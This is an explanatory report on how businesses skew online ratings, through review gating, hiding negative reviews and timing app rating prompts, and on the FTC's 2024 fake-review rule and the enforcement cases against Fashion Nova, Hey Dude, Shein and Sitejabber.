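The ban is still in force. Google's *Prohibited & restricted content* policy for Google Maps allows merchants to encourage reviews of genuine experiences if they offer no incentive and don't try to influence the rating or the text. They may not press customers to post while on the premises, set staff a quota of reviews to collect, or ask for reviews that name a particular employee. The last two restrictions cover ways of choosing customers without a satisfaction survey. For example, a hairdresser who must collect ten reviews a month will naturally ask the clients who seemed happy.

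Google depends partly on customers to report violations, because gating happens in private messages that it doesn't see. Google's *Report business conduct* form lets people report that a business discouraged negative reviews or solicited only positive ones, and attach screenshots. Besides removing the reviews, Google may restrict the profile of a business that breaks the policy, according to its *Business Profile restrictions for policy violations*. But few customers can tell that a business is gating reviews, because happy customers see an ordinary request for a review and unhappy ones see a company that seems to care about complaints.

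Yelp tells users in its guidelines that "Businesses should never ask customers to write reviews" (Yelp). It has defended this rule by predicting that "most business owners are only going to ask for reviews from their happy customers", which would bias the listing over time (Practical Ecommerce). The ban also covers asking friends, family and people on mailing lists (Search Engine Land, *Yelp increasingly cracking down on ‘review solicitation’ across the internet*).

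Yelp has become stricter about businesses asking for reviews. Search Engine Land's *3 inconsistencies in Yelp’s review solicitation crackdown* reports that when its writer once sent Yelp the text of an email requesting reviews, support staff discouraged the email but did not call it a violation. Yelp later said it would lower the search position of businesses that systematically ask for reviews, and might put a warning on their pages. The article objects that Yelp was telling businesses not to request reviews anywhere, even on other companies' sites.

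Critics also point out that Yelp and Google themselves urge users to write reviews. These requests affect ratings less than sellers' requests do, because a review site gains little by making one restaurant look better than another. When Airbnb offered guests coupons for writing reviews, the average rating fell.

A ban on asking for reviews is easier to enforce than a ban on asking selectively. A single email requesting a review proves that a business broke Yelp's rule, whereas Google would need to know which customers did not get the email. But under Yelp's rule, the rating depends on which customers choose to post without being asked. In the example, the rating could be 3.38 stars if unhappy customers are twice as likely to post as happy ones, or 4.21 if they are half as likely. Google's rule would bring the rating close to the true 3.85 if businesses obeyed it and asked everyone.

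Local Visibility System (2026), a blog, reported in April 2026 that Yelp had apparently begun asking reviewers whether the business had requested the review. The blog warned that competitors could post five-star reviews and falsely answer yes to get a business into trouble, but it also doubted that Yelp would do much with the answers. For owners who ask for reviews anyway, it suggested, among other things, skipping customers whose moods are hard to read. An owner who follows that advice to avoid a penalty ends up screening customers by mood, which is a form of review gating.

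### Hiding reviews on a seller's own site

A customer screened out by a review gate can still post on Google or Yelp, but on a seller's own website, the seller decides which reviews appear. If the shop in the example hid every review below four stars, it would show an average of 4.71 no matter how many angry customers wrote in.

In the earlier restaurant example, hiding bad reviews raised the average faster than adding good ones, and this difference grows with the rating. On a page with many reviews averaging *R* stars, deleting a one-star review raises the average about (*R* − 1) ÷ (5 − *R*) times as much as adding a five-star review. That is 2.5 times as much at an average of 3.85, and nearly 6 times at 4.4, the average rating of the Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook.

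Fashion Nova, a California clothing retailer, was the first company that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued for hiding negative reviews. It asked customers for reviews on its product pages and by email. Each product page showed an average rating and a chart of the number of reviews at each star level. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Fashion Nova, LLC*, the company used another firm's software that could automatically post reviews above a chosen rating and hold the rest for approval. From late 2015 to November 2019, Fashion Nova let four- and five-star reviews post automatically and never approved hundreds of thousands of lower ones.

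The site did not claim to publish every review. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) noted that the FTC alleged only an implied claim that the reviews reflected the views of everyone who had submitted one. Shoppers who see a "write a review" button above a chart running from one to five stars will reasonably assume that one-star reviews would appear there. But this argument does not obviously extend to gating, in which unhappy customers never submit a review for the business to hide. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, issued in 2024, likewise lists certain kinds of review suppression as prohibited practices, but not selective requests.

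Digital Commerce 360 reported that Fashion Nova denied wrongdoing, but the company settled for $4.2 million. The FTC's final order (2022) also barred it from suppressing customer reviews. About $2.4 million later went to 148,351 customers, with a median refund of $16, according to Fox Business' *Retailer Fashion Nova suppressed negative online reviews, $2.4M going to customers*. If the company hid at least 200,000 reviews, the settlement cost it no more than $21 per review. The fake Amazon review described earlier cost $19.40 and would have improved the rating much less.

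The retail analyst Sucharita Kodali told Digital Commerce 360 that it was hard to know how common review suppression was, because it would come to light only if someone whose review had disappeared reported it. Kodali also described how brands leave a product's reviews alone but relaunch it as a new item with no reviews. Shoppers don't always realize that it is the old product.

Yotpo, the software company that managed Fashion Nova's reviews, also managed them for many other retailers, so the FTC could see how widespread the practice was. When the FTC proposed its rule in 2023, it reported that more than 4,500 of Yotpo's merchants had automatically published only four- and five-star reviews. A merchant may have a legitimate reason to hold a review for approval, such as checking for spam or abuse. But merchants that held one-star reviews published just 21 percent of them, and those that held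 two-star reviews published 31 percent. It is hard to believe that most of the unpublished reviews were spam.

In the earlier example of 100 submitted reviews, those rates would raise the average from 3.85 to between 4.3 and 4.5, depending on how many three-star reviews appeared. Merchants could therefore get most of the benefit without hiding every complaint. A page with a few one-star reviews may also look more believable than a page without any.

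After the FTC began investigating, Yotpo made clear to its clients that they had to post negative reviews promptly, and began posting them automatically if clients didn't act in time. Yotpo now tells merchants that they may reject a review only for reasons such as offensive language, false claims, spam or private information. Merchants can still choose to automatically publish only the reviews that pass a star-rating or AI sentiment filter, and check the rest themselves.

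Checking only low-star reviews raises the rating slightly, even if the merchant rejects only those that break the rules. Suppose one in ten reviews at every star level breaks the rules, and the merchant removes the rule-breaking reviews with three stars or fewer. The average in the example rises from 3.85 to 3.91, because those with four or five stars stay up. Applying the same checks to every review would avoid this.

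Hey Dude, a shoe retailer, went further than Fashion Nova by describing its reviews as complete. Reviews on each product page appeared under the heading "Real, unedited reviews from HEYDUDE fans". According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023), the company failed to publish more than 80 percent of its one-, two- and three-star reviews between January 2020 and June 2022. Staff had written instructions to publish certain types of reviews only if they were positive. The FTC said Hey Dude changed its practices only after receiving a formal demand for information.

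Withholding 80 percent of the low ratings in the example leaves 6 of the 30 and gives a rating of 4.49, the same as a gate that a few unhappy customers get around. Shoppers would see the same page in both cases, but only the retailer that suppressed reviews has a file of rejected ones for an investigator to find.

Regulators elsewhere have found the same practice in other trades. The FTC's 2023 proposal describes an Australian site for booking medical appointments that admitted to withholding about 17,000 patient reviews. The site had also edited another 3,000 to cut criticism or embellish praise. A New Zealand court fined a holiday rental site that published no reviews below 3.5 stars and removed negative comments. A 2019 European Union directive prohibits publishing only positive reviews and deleting negative ones.

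### Shein

The largest settlement so far in a case that included hidden reviews is with the fast-fashion retailer Shein. On November 24, 2026, the FTC sued three Shein companies and announced that they had agreed to pay $100 million.

*Shein agrees to $100M FTC settlement over alleged shipping delays* (Richards, 2026) describes allegations that Shein's system checked reviews for certain helpful words. According to the allegations, it automatically approved reviews with those words if they gave four or five stars, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening, which delayed or blocked them. The alleged deception was applying a stricter test to critical reviews that were just as useful. Selecting for helpful words would be defensible on its own, since a comment on how a dress fits is more useful than "great!".

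Even delaying a complaint can help the seller. A dress in fashion for six weeks may sell out before a complaint held back for a month appears on the product page.

The FTC also alleged that Shein suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned items, while presenting its reviews as an accurate reflection of buyers' opinions. Excluding these shoppers filters out many of the least satisfied customers, even without selecting by star rating. If all 150 one-star buyers in the example returned their purchases, excluding their reviews would raise the average from 3.85 to 4.35.

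The FTC also accused Shein of advertising fast delivery on orders that came weeks or months late, or never. It said that Shein shipped nearly a million packages a day to the United States but had only five agents answering customers' calls in September 2025. It alleged that the company had no audits to support claims about its suppliers' labor standards, and that some cotton sold as American came from China.

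Shein neither admits nor denies the allegations. It told the Associated Press that the agreement "does not constitute an admission of liability" and that it still disagrees with parts of the FTC's account of its business, but that it had agreed to strengthen its consumer practices and compliance (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). TechNode's *SHEIN agrees to $100 million settlement* (2026) reports that Shein made a similar statement to the stock exchange.

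The proposed order would bar Shein from suppressing negative reviews or reviews from shoppers who returned items. It would also require compliance reports for six years and let the FTC monitor the company for fifteen. In early December, the order still needed a federal judge's signature, Hooke (2026) reported in *Shopped at Shein?* for Newsday.

Shein's $100 million payment is about 24 times Fashion Nova's, but it is less than one day's sales for Shein, which had revenue of $41.9 billion in 2025. The payment is also a poor measure of what hiding reviews costs a company, because the FTC has not said how much of the money, if any, relates to the reviews. A lawyer who spoke to Newsday thought the case centered on customers whose orders arrived late or not at all.

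## Rating requests timed for a good moment in apps

Shein allegedly held back complaints that customers had already written. The developer of a phone app can prevent many complaints from being written at all by choosing when to show a rating prompt, a request for a rating inside the app. If the prompt appears just after a win or a finished lesson and never after a crash, the ratings reflect only the app's better moments, even though they are sincere and come from unpaid users.

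Replit, whose tools let people build apps, advises developers to ask for a rating after a win, a new high score or a level up, and adds that "the moment matters more than how often you ask".

### How the moment affects the rating

A well-timed rating request reaches users when they are in a good mood. It also misses people who gave up early, as Steam's request at three hours of play does.

Suppose 1,000 people install a puzzle game. Of these, 400 dislike it, soon delete it, and would give it 2.5 stars on average. The other 600 keep playing and would give it 4.4 stars on an ordinary day. The average across all 1,000 is 3.64 stars. If the game asks for a rating after a player's fourth win, only the 600 see the prompt, and the rating is 4.4. If winning also makes them 0.2 stars more generous, the rating is 4.6.

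In general, if a share *p* of users stay, *a* is the average they would give, *b* is the average from those who leave, and a good moment adds *d* stars, the prompt overstates the average opinion by

(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) + *d*.

In the example, missing the people who left adds 0.76 stars and the good mood adds 0.2.

Reviews on Steam provide some evidence that people who quit an app early affect its ratings. Chen and colleagues found that before Steam began asking players for reviews, 65 percent of the reviews written in the first two hours of play were positive, compared with 81 percent of all reviews.

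There is less evidence on mood. Jones reports in *Unlocking the data behind the iOS Rating Prompt* that Keepsafe, an app for storing private photos, tested its own imitation of Apple's rating prompt. Keepsafe's average rating rose by a small but statistically significant amount when it stopped showing the prompt for at least seven days after a crash. However, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Ask for customer reviews at the right time*, found in two field experiments that the timing of reminders to post a review had a negligible effect on ratings. But those experiments tested how soon a reminder should arrive, and a reminder that arrives a few days later does not reach a customer at a moment of success.

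### Asking "Enjoying the app?" first

Some developers first ask a question such as "Enjoying the app?" and request a public rating only if the user says yes. This turns a timed prompt into review gating. Critical Moments (2024), a blog on app development, describes a version that imitates the store's own rating screen. Users who tap four stars or fewer get a feedback form instead of the real prompt, and may believe they have rated the app publicly.

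The house-hunting app Realtor.com asks users how they feel about it after they do something valuable, such as saving a property as a favorite, according to *How to improve your app store rating*, a guide by the marketing company MessageGears. It then asks only those who answer positively to rate it. MessageGears credits this method with the app's average of 4.7 stars from almost 900,000 reviews, but gives no earlier rating for comparison.

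### What Apple and Google leave to the developer

Apple and Google run the two main app stores, and both offer a standard prompt that lets users rate an app without leaving it. Apple made its version compulsory in 2017, when it announced that it would "disallow custom review prompts", as MacRumors' *iOS 11 Requires Developers to Use Apple's New In-App Ratings API* (2017) reported. Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, last updated in February 2026, still ban custom prompts. They also forbid manipulating reviews, and Apple can expel developers who do so and remove their apps.

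| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| How often a user can see the prompt | At most three times per app in 365 days | A limit that Google can change and gives no number for |
| Prompts of the developer's own design | Forbidden | Developers must show Google's card unaltered |
| Asking for the user's opinion first | Apple's rule on reviews does not mention it | Google tells developers not to |
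| Choice of moment | Developer | Developer |

Google tells developers who use its rating prompt not to ask users anything beforehand, including opinion questions such as "Do you like the app?" Apple's ban on custom prompts could cover the same question, but a developer can argue that "Enjoying the app?" asks for an opinion, not a review. App makers have drawn fine distinctions under Apple's rule before. Steamclock (2019), an app studio, wrote that Apple's reviewers consistently allowed a button that takes users to the App Store to leave a rating, because users choose to tap it and it doesn't interrupt them.

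Apple and Google both let developers choose when to ask for a rating, and both encourage them to pick a good moment. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises asking "when users are most likely to feel satisfaction with your app", for instance after they complete a level or a task. Google tells developers to let people use the app enough to give useful feedback, but also to "target the best possible moment".

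Developers can have a good reason to wait before asking for a rating. The sample app in Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* asks only after a user has completed a three-step process at least four times and then paused on the final screen. Apple explains that experienced users can give better feedback, and someone who has opened a budgeting app once can't say much about it. The pause also keeps the prompt from interrupting the next task. But the sample app never prompts users who give up before then because the process keeps failing.

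The limits on frequency reduce pestering, but they also give developers more reason to choose the moment carefully. A developer who could ask every day would reach users in all moods, but with only three requests a year, it makes sense to save them for when users are likely to be in a good mood. Apptentive, which sells feedback tools to app makers, gave this advice in a piece published by Business 2 Community, and Google gives its own limit as a reason to choose the moment well.

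Google's success story *Babbel increases ratings volume by 64% with In-App Review API* describes how the language-learning app put its rating prompt after achievements such as a finished lesson "to increase the chance of positive reviews". In the 19 days after the change, Babbel's daily average rating was 0.11 stars higher than in the 19 days before, and it received 64 percent more ratings. Babbel introduced an easier prompt and the favorable timing together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Google's policy on *User Ratings, Reviews, and Installs* prohibits any manipulation of ratings, including paid reviews and forced pop-ups, but Google evidently does not count Babbel's timing as manipulation.

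Developers do not always follow the advice, and the limits may not always work. Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, wrote in April that many apps ignore much of Apple's guidance. Users can switch off Apple's prompts for all their apps, but the prompts are on by default. In *Urgent*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a Czech timetable app reported that users were seeing Apple's prompt repeatedly. The developer estimated that this had led to dozens of negative reviews, so a prompt can also lower an app's rating if it annoys people enough.

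### Apple Podcasts in 2021

A rating prompt greatly raised the score of Apple's Podcasts app, even though the app itself hardly changed. Apple opened its own apps to public ratings in September 2021. By early October, Podcasts had 1.8 stars from about 1,000 ratings, according to AppleInsider's *Apple seemingly inflates Podcasts app rating with new review prompt*, and many users were unhappy with its design. On October 25, Apple released iOS 15.1, which added a rating prompt to Podcasts. By mid-November, the app had 4.6 stars from more than 18,000 ratings. MacRumors' *New Apple Podcasts Rating Prompt Artificially Boosts App Store Score* (2021) reported a score of 4.7 on November 19 and no major changes to the app.

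Those figures imply that the roughly 17,000 new ratings averaged about 4.8 stars (18,000 × 4.6, minus 1,000 × 1.8, divided by 17,000). The old ratings now carried little weight, so the average could rise without the critics changing their minds or deleting their ratings.

Many of the new reviewers were praising a podcast, not the app. Podcast Movement's *Recent Ratings for Apple Podcasts Aren't What They Seem* looked at the 50 newest reviews on November 17, 2021, and found that at least 36 were clearly about a particular podcast. Two days later, *I Reviewed the Last 100 Apple Podcasts App Reviews and They're Hilarious*, on the blog Birchtree, counted 41 such reviews among the latest 100. All 41 gave five stars, while the 59 about the app averaged two.

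Birchtree did not think Apple had planned this. Podcast hosts constantly ask listeners for five-star ratings, so a listener who is asked for stars during a show may well assume the rating is for the show. Not all of Apple's other apps benefited in the same way. Engadget's *Apple Podcasts app ratings flip after the company starts prompting users* noted that Apple Maps still had only 2.8 stars.

The confusion may not explain the whole rise. Birchtree's 100 reviews average 3.2 stars, far below the 4.8 for the new ratings, so most of the praise must have come from people who left a star rating without writing a review. Some of them were surely rating a show, but others may have liked the app well enough and never thought of visiting its App Store page.

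Jones reports that in Keepsafe's test, 12.2 percent of the people who gave one star went on to write a review, compared with 0.05 percent of those who gave five. The written reviews of an app that prompts users for ratings will therefore give a much more negative impression than its star ratings.

### Ratings collected before the goods arrive

Asking for a rating too early can also make a seller look better than it is. In November 2024 the FTC accused Sitejabber, a review platform for online businesses, of collecting ratings from shoppers who had not yet received anything. The FTC said a survey just after checkout asked them to "rate your overall shopping experience so far" on a five-star scale and then type a quick message. Such a rating can reflect how easy the website was to use, but not whether the product arrived or how well it held up.

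Sitejabber counted these ratings in the averages on its clients' profile pages, which also reached Google's search results. The FTC's *Sitejabber; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) says the company also gave clients a tool for showing ratings of individual products on their own sites. The FTC alleged that Sitejabber deceptively presented all of these ratings as the experience of customers who had received what they bought.

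For one business, more than 98 percent of the reviews came from the checkout survey. Without them, its page would have shown 1,443 reviews averaging 2.19 stars, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit in *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. Those 1,443 were less than 2 percent of the total, so the page must have shown more than 72,000 reviews. If the checkout ratings averaged 4.5 stars, the displayed rating would have been about 4.45. The 2.19 average may be skewed too, because angry customers may be quicker to post without being asked.

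The settlement involved no payment. It bars Sitejabber from falsely claiming that its ratings come from people who received the product or service, and the FTC had approved the final order by early January 2025, according to Crowell's *FTC Announces Final Order Against AI-Enabled Review Platform Sitejabber* (2025). Sitejabber says, in an account published by SmartCustomer, that it announced changes in January 2024 to how it collected and displayed reviews, and that the FTC approved them before issuing its complaint.

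Ferguson (2024) explained in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the FTC treated the case as ordinary deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A shop may still ask customers about its checkout if it presents the answers as opinions of the checkout. This reasoning does not easily extend to a prompt shown after a player wins a game, because the player has used the product.

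Asking for a rating during onboarding, the introductory screens that a new user sees, is a much clearer case of optimizing ratings instead of quality than waiting for a good moment. Some apps collected thousands of five-star ratings this way before users had done anything meaningful, according to *Don't prompt ratings during onboarding*, an article by RevenueCat, which provides subscription software for apps. Apple has started rejecting such apps under its rule against manipulating reviews.

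RevenueCat suggests that developers replace these early prompts with a "happiness engine", code that tracks how people use the app and prompts them for a review when a positive one is most likely. Apple's stricter enforcement stops developers from asking people who know nothing about the app, but developers can still time their requests for when experienced users are happiest.

### Whether prompts correct ratings or inflate them

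Developers have a serious argument for prompts, since unprompted ratings can be too low, as in the earlier example of the shop. Without a prompt, users have to find an app's page in the store to rate it, and people with a grievance are more likely to take the trouble. The 1.8 stars for Apple Podcasts came from about 1,000 people, a small fraction of its audience.

Apptentive studied 59 of its customers' apps that had adopted Apple's rating prompt. The median number of ratings rose from 5 a day to 162. Average ratings rose by 20 percent, which would take an app from 3.5 stars to 4.2, and nine apps in ten improved. Apptentive concluded that the "silent majority" was finally being heard. But the company sells tools for timing such requests, and one would also expect ratings to rise if developers were asking when users were likely to be pleased.

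Studies of retailers avoid some of this problem, because a retailer that emails its customers does not know who has just had a success. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) compared two groups of reviewers at four large online retailers. Verified buyers who responded to an email gave up to half a star more, on average, than people who came to the website unprompted to post a review. The emailed buyers' ratings also stayed stable over time, while the other group's declined.

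Askalidis and Malthouse think that people who post on the website are partly reacting to the reviews they see there, whereas the emails requesting reviews did not show any. When a retailer began sending these emails, the number and character of unprompted reviews did not change, whereas unprompted reviews fell under the TripAdvisor program described earlier.

When two groups' ratings differ by half a star, a researcher can tell which is closer to the opinion of all customers only by knowing what the silent customers thought. Karaman (2021) could make this comparison in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* because the firm in the study also collected private satisfaction ratings. According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, asking for reviews brought in customers with moderate experiences and made the public ratings more representative. Airbnb's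 coupons also brought in reviews from guests with middling stays, although there the average rating fell. Prompts can evidently correct a rating in either direction, depending on who had been silent.

Chen and colleagues estimate that 96 percent of the reviews added by Steam's request just above the three-hour mark were positive, compared with 86 percent of those written just below it. Players on both sides of the mark had played for almost the same time, so early quitting does not explain the gap. The difference suggests that players who review without being asked are more critical than others who have played just as long. Steam's request therefore corrects one bias by including satisfied players who would not otherwise have left a review, but adds to another by giving more weight to people who kept playing.

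At first, the change made little overall difference to someone comparing games. Chen and colleagues sampled 50 reviews for each of 1,066 games, ranked the games by those reviews, and compared the ranking with critics' scores on the website Metacritic. The correlation was 0.42 before the change and 0.41 soon after it, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ratings rose for most games, so the order barely changed. With 200 reviews per game, the correlation had fallen from 0.42 to 0.35 by 2021–22, but many games had changed since the critics scored them, and the study can't show how much of the fall the request caused.

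After Steam began asking players for reviews, its ratings reflected changes in players' opinions less well. Before then, when the share of positive reviews among players in their first two hours fell by 10 points, the share among those at three to four hours fell by about 7. Afterwards it fell by about 2. Among players at two to three hours, whom Steam had not yet asked, the drop shrank only from about 8 points to 6. Roughly half of the lost responsiveness at three to four hours is arithmetic, since a score close to 100 percent has less room to move. The rest is because prompted reviewers responded only about half as strongly as voluntary ones.

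Serious failures still lowered scores after the change. When developers publicly acknowledged problems such as outages or lost progress, the score over all reviews fell by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 before the change, although only 25 failures from the later period were usable. Angry players seem to complain whether or not anyone asks. A gradual decline is easier to miss, and a buyer who sees a steady 4.7 may not realize that the app has become worse since most of its ratings came in.

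Steam's owner, Valve, decides when to ask players for a review, so a game's developer can't time the request to follow a victory. Apple and Google could do the same for apps. Their software already controls whether a prompt appears, and it could also show the prompt at a random moment in the user's sessions, including sessions that ended in defeat or a crash. The ratings would still leave out people who had deleted the app, but they would no longer depend on when the developer chose to ask.

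## The 2024 US rule on fake reviews and its enforcement

Sitejabber settled with the FTC in 2024 without paying anything. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, already made misleading reviews illegal, but the FTC generally could not fine a company for a first violation. Its *Trade Regulation Rule*, which took effect on October 21, 2024, as Part 465 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, largely removed this limit for a list of specific practices. For these, the FTC can now ask a court for civil penalties, which are fines paid to the government.

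### Why the FTC wanted a rule

Even getting refunds for shoppers had become difficult. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section of the FTC Act that lets the agency go straight to federal court does not let it recover money for consumers. To get refunds after that ruling, according to the FTC, the agency first had to hold an administrative proceeding, issue a cease-and-desist order and wait out any appeals. It then had to prove in a separate federal lawsuit that the seller's conduct was fraudulent or dishonest. When a seller breaks a specific rule, however, the FTC can seek both refunds and penalties in a single lawsuit.

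Penalties matter because refunds alone are a weak deterrent. Suppose an owner gains *G* by cheating and has a chance *p* of getting caught. An owner who only has to give back the gain can expect to keep (1 − *p*)*G*, which is positive unless detection is certain. If there is also a penalty *F*, the expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*,

and cheating loses money on average once *p* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*).

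The restaurant in the earlier example needed 18 fake reviews to go from 3 stars to 4. If each half star is worth $800 a week, the owner gains about $83,000 in a year. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so if a court counted each review as one violation and imposed the maximum, the owner would owe about $956,000. Cheating would then stop being profitable once the chance of getting caught reached 8 percent.

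Courts can impose less than the maximum penalty. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, they consider the violator's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay, and the effect on the business. But each day of a continuing violation can count separately. The maximum rises with inflation in most years, but Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) listed it as $53,088 in October 2026, the same as in 2025.

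### What the rule bans

The rule covers star ratings even without text. Section 465.2 prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what they experienced. It also prohibits buying such reviews if the business knew or should have known they were false. The same section covers testimonials, the customer quotes that companies use in advertising.

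The ban covers fake reviews written by AI. The FTC noted that AI tools let people produce large numbers of realistic fakes quickly and cheaply, and said it hoped the rule would deter this. A review is fake if it makes a false claim about a customer, so a chatbot's account of an invented dinner breaks the rule just as a person's would. The ban does not obviously apply to a real diner who uses a chatbot to tidy up an honest account.

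Section 465.4 prohibits businesses from offering money, discounts or other rewards on the condition that a review be positive or negative. A hotel, for example, cannot pay for negative reviews of a competitor. The condition can also be implied. One of the FTC's examples is a coupon offered to customers who "tell us how much you loved" their visit. The offer does not mention stars, but a customer who hated the visit would reasonably conclude that they did not qualify. "Tell us about your visit" would not imply that the review had to be positive.

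The sellers who recruited reviewers on Facebook would violate section 465.4 because they paid refunds only for five-star reviews. Many of their reviewers also praised products they had never opened, which section 465.2 covers if the seller should have known. But most of the sellers that researchers could trace were in China, where a US agency may struggle to collect a penalty.

Section 465.5 covers reviews by insiders. An officer or manager may not review the business without clearly disclosing the connection. Managers also risk liability if they ask employees or close relatives for reviews without telling them to disclose the connection. The section applies even to sincere reviews. A chef's brother may love the restaurant, but readers would give his five-star review less weight if they knew who he was.

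Under section 465.6, a business may not present a website or organization it controls as an independent source of opinions about products like its own. For example, a mattress company could not run a supposedly independent "best mattresses" site that ranks its own model first. The section does not apply to ordinary customer reviews on a company's own site, which the other sections cover.

Section 465.7, on review suppression, prohibits anyone from using groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation or knowingly false public accusations to prevent or remove a review. It also prohibits a business from claiming that the reviews on its own site are most or all of those submitted when it is withholding some because they are negative. The claim can be implied, as it allegedly was at Fashion Nova.

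A business may still reject reviews for reasons other than their sentiment, such as obscenity, private information or a reasonable belief that a review is fake, but it must apply the same criteria to all reviews. A merchant who checks only low-star reviews for obscenity does not meet this condition.

Section 465.8 bans selling or buying fake followers, views and other indicators of social media influence. The ban applies only if the buyer or seller knew or should have known the indicators were fake, and the indicators misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. It therefore covers a skincare brand that buys fake followers to attract customers, but not a teenager who buys them to impress classmates.

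### What it leaves alone

Section 465.4 allows incentives for reviews as long as they don't depend on whether the review is positive or negative. It would allow Airbnb's coupons, Taobao's rebates and Amazon's Vine program, because reviewers got the same reward whatever they wrote. The old free-product reviews on Amazon are harder to classify, because sellers officially accepted any rating but favored generous reviewers. Whether that implies a condition that reviews be positive would depend on what the sellers said and did.

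Rewarding customers for reviews can be illegal if the reward isn't disclosed, even when it doesn't depend on praise. AmeriFreight, a broker that arranges car shipping, gave customers $50 off if they agreed to review it, and advertised its good reviews without mentioning the discount. The FTC brought a case over this in 2015. Because the discount did not depend on praise, it would probably not violate 465.4 today, and the FTC would again have to rely on Section 5.

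Review gating also falls outside section 465.4. A dentist who sends the Google link only to satisfied patients gives them nothing for their reviews, so there is no conditional incentive. Section 465.7 doesn't apply either, because the unhappy patients submitted no reviews for the dentist to hide, and the reviews are on Google's site. Gating can still be deceptive or unfair under Section 5.

Under the rule, a business that practices gating loses one exemption. Parts of section 465.2 hold a business responsible for reviews and testimonials that it should have recognized as false. The rule exempts those that result from "generalized solicitations", such as an email inviting all buyers to describe their experience. The exemption does not cover requests sent only to customers the business believes are happy. Gating is not itself a violation, and losing the exemption matters only if the reviews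 are false.

A second exemption in 465.2 protects businesses that merely host reviews. Under the provisions it covers, a retailer is not liable just because a fake review appears on its product page. The law firm Crowell mentions both exemptions in discussing Sitejabber and concludes that the FTC will still pursue deceptive practices that do not technically violate the rule.

The FTC also dropped its proposed Section 465.3, which would have banned moving reviews from one product to a substantially different one, for example by replacing a popular phone charger with a blender on the same product page. The FTC had found this practice to be common, but announced in January 2024 that it would not go ahead with the provision. Section 5 of the FTC Act still applies to the practice.

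The rule also does not require review platforms to look for fake reviews. Consumer Reports and other groups asked for such a requirement, but the FTC replied that it was beyond the scope of the rulemaking, which concerned the people responsible for clearly unfair or deceptive practices. The rule therefore gives Amazon no new reason to delete bought reviews quickly.

Sellers also face legal risks outside the rule. In 2025 the FTC sued NextMed, a seller of weight-loss programs. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the complaint included a novel charge that NextMed had acted unfairly by trying to manipulate how favorable its reviews on another company's website were. The conduct dated from 2022, before the rule existed, so the FTC used Section 5. If courts accept this theory, it could also apply to some kinds of review gating.

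### What a business has to know

Sellers violate some sections of the rule only if they knew or should have known about the deception. A restaurant that buys reviews from a marketing agency, for example, may not know they are fake, but it still breaks the rule if it should have known. An owner who pays an agency for fifty five-star reviews within a few days should know that they won't come from diners.

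To win civil penalties, the FTC must also show that the business had actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances", that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. The FTC doesn't have to show this to obtain refunds, so a seller who broke the rule without knowing it existed can still have to compensate customers for their losses.

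The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association that represents more than 700 media, advertising and technology companies, argued that compliance would cost businesses more than the FTC expected, particularly under the "should have known" standard. A company that may be liable for fakes it failed to notice has a reason to pay for checks on its agencies and testimonials, even if it has never cheated.

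### The argument over costs and benefits

The IAB's objection led to a second day of hearings before an administrative law judge. The association's only witness was its head of public policy, a lawyer, who described two surveys of members. The surveys drew 18 and 19 responses, less than 3 percent of the membership. Only a few respondents estimated their costs, and none explained how they arrived at the figures.

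The judge found the surveys too small and too poorly documented to show that costs would be more than minimal, but also could not find that costs would be minimal. The judge had earlier pointed out that the question might not matter, since even costs of more than double the FTC's estimate arguably would not change the outcome. The FTC kept its conclusion that honest businesses would face relatively small costs.

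The FTC expected the main benefit to be deterrence. It also counted shoppers making better purchases, shoppers saving time because they could rely more on average ratings, and fairer competition for honest sellers. How much these benefits are worth depends on how much harm fake reviews do and how much of it the rule prevents, and both are hard to measure. The earlier estimates of shoppers' losses ranged from about 1 percent of the price on Amazon to 12 percent in the British experiment.

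Even the lower figure could justify modest compliance costs. A 1 percent loss on $1 billion of annual sales is $10 million a year. If the rule prevented a tenth of that loss, it would save shoppers $1 million a year, and the sellers behind those sales could spend up to that amount on compliance before the costs exceeded this benefit. The one-tenth figure is an assumption, and whether the rule prevents that much harm depends on enforcement.

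### Ten warning letters

The FTC took no public action under the rule's first 14 months. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies, which Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) calls the first enforcement sweep under the rule. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) cites the rule by name and warns that violations can lead to civil penalties.

The FTC did not name the companies in its announcement. Near Media's *5-Star Fraud* identified them later through a freedom of information request. They were six property managers, three personal injury law firms and one accounting firm, most of them small or regional.

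The property managers allegedly rewarded tenants for high ratings. One gave a $15 lease credit for a five-star Google review, and another gave $10 Starbucks cards. A third entered tenants who posted five-star reviews in a raffle for a 50-inch television, with no limit on entries. The accounting firm took $100 off its fee for clients who posted five stars. All seven were clear cases of conditional incentives, and some of the rewards were smaller than the $19.40 that a fake Amazon review cost in the earlier example.

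The law firms had each offered employees, rather than reviewers, a $50 bonus or gift card for every five-star review from friends or relatives who had never been clients. These reviews were fake because the reviewers had no experience with the firm. Paying employees to collect reviews from real clients would not by itself break the rule.

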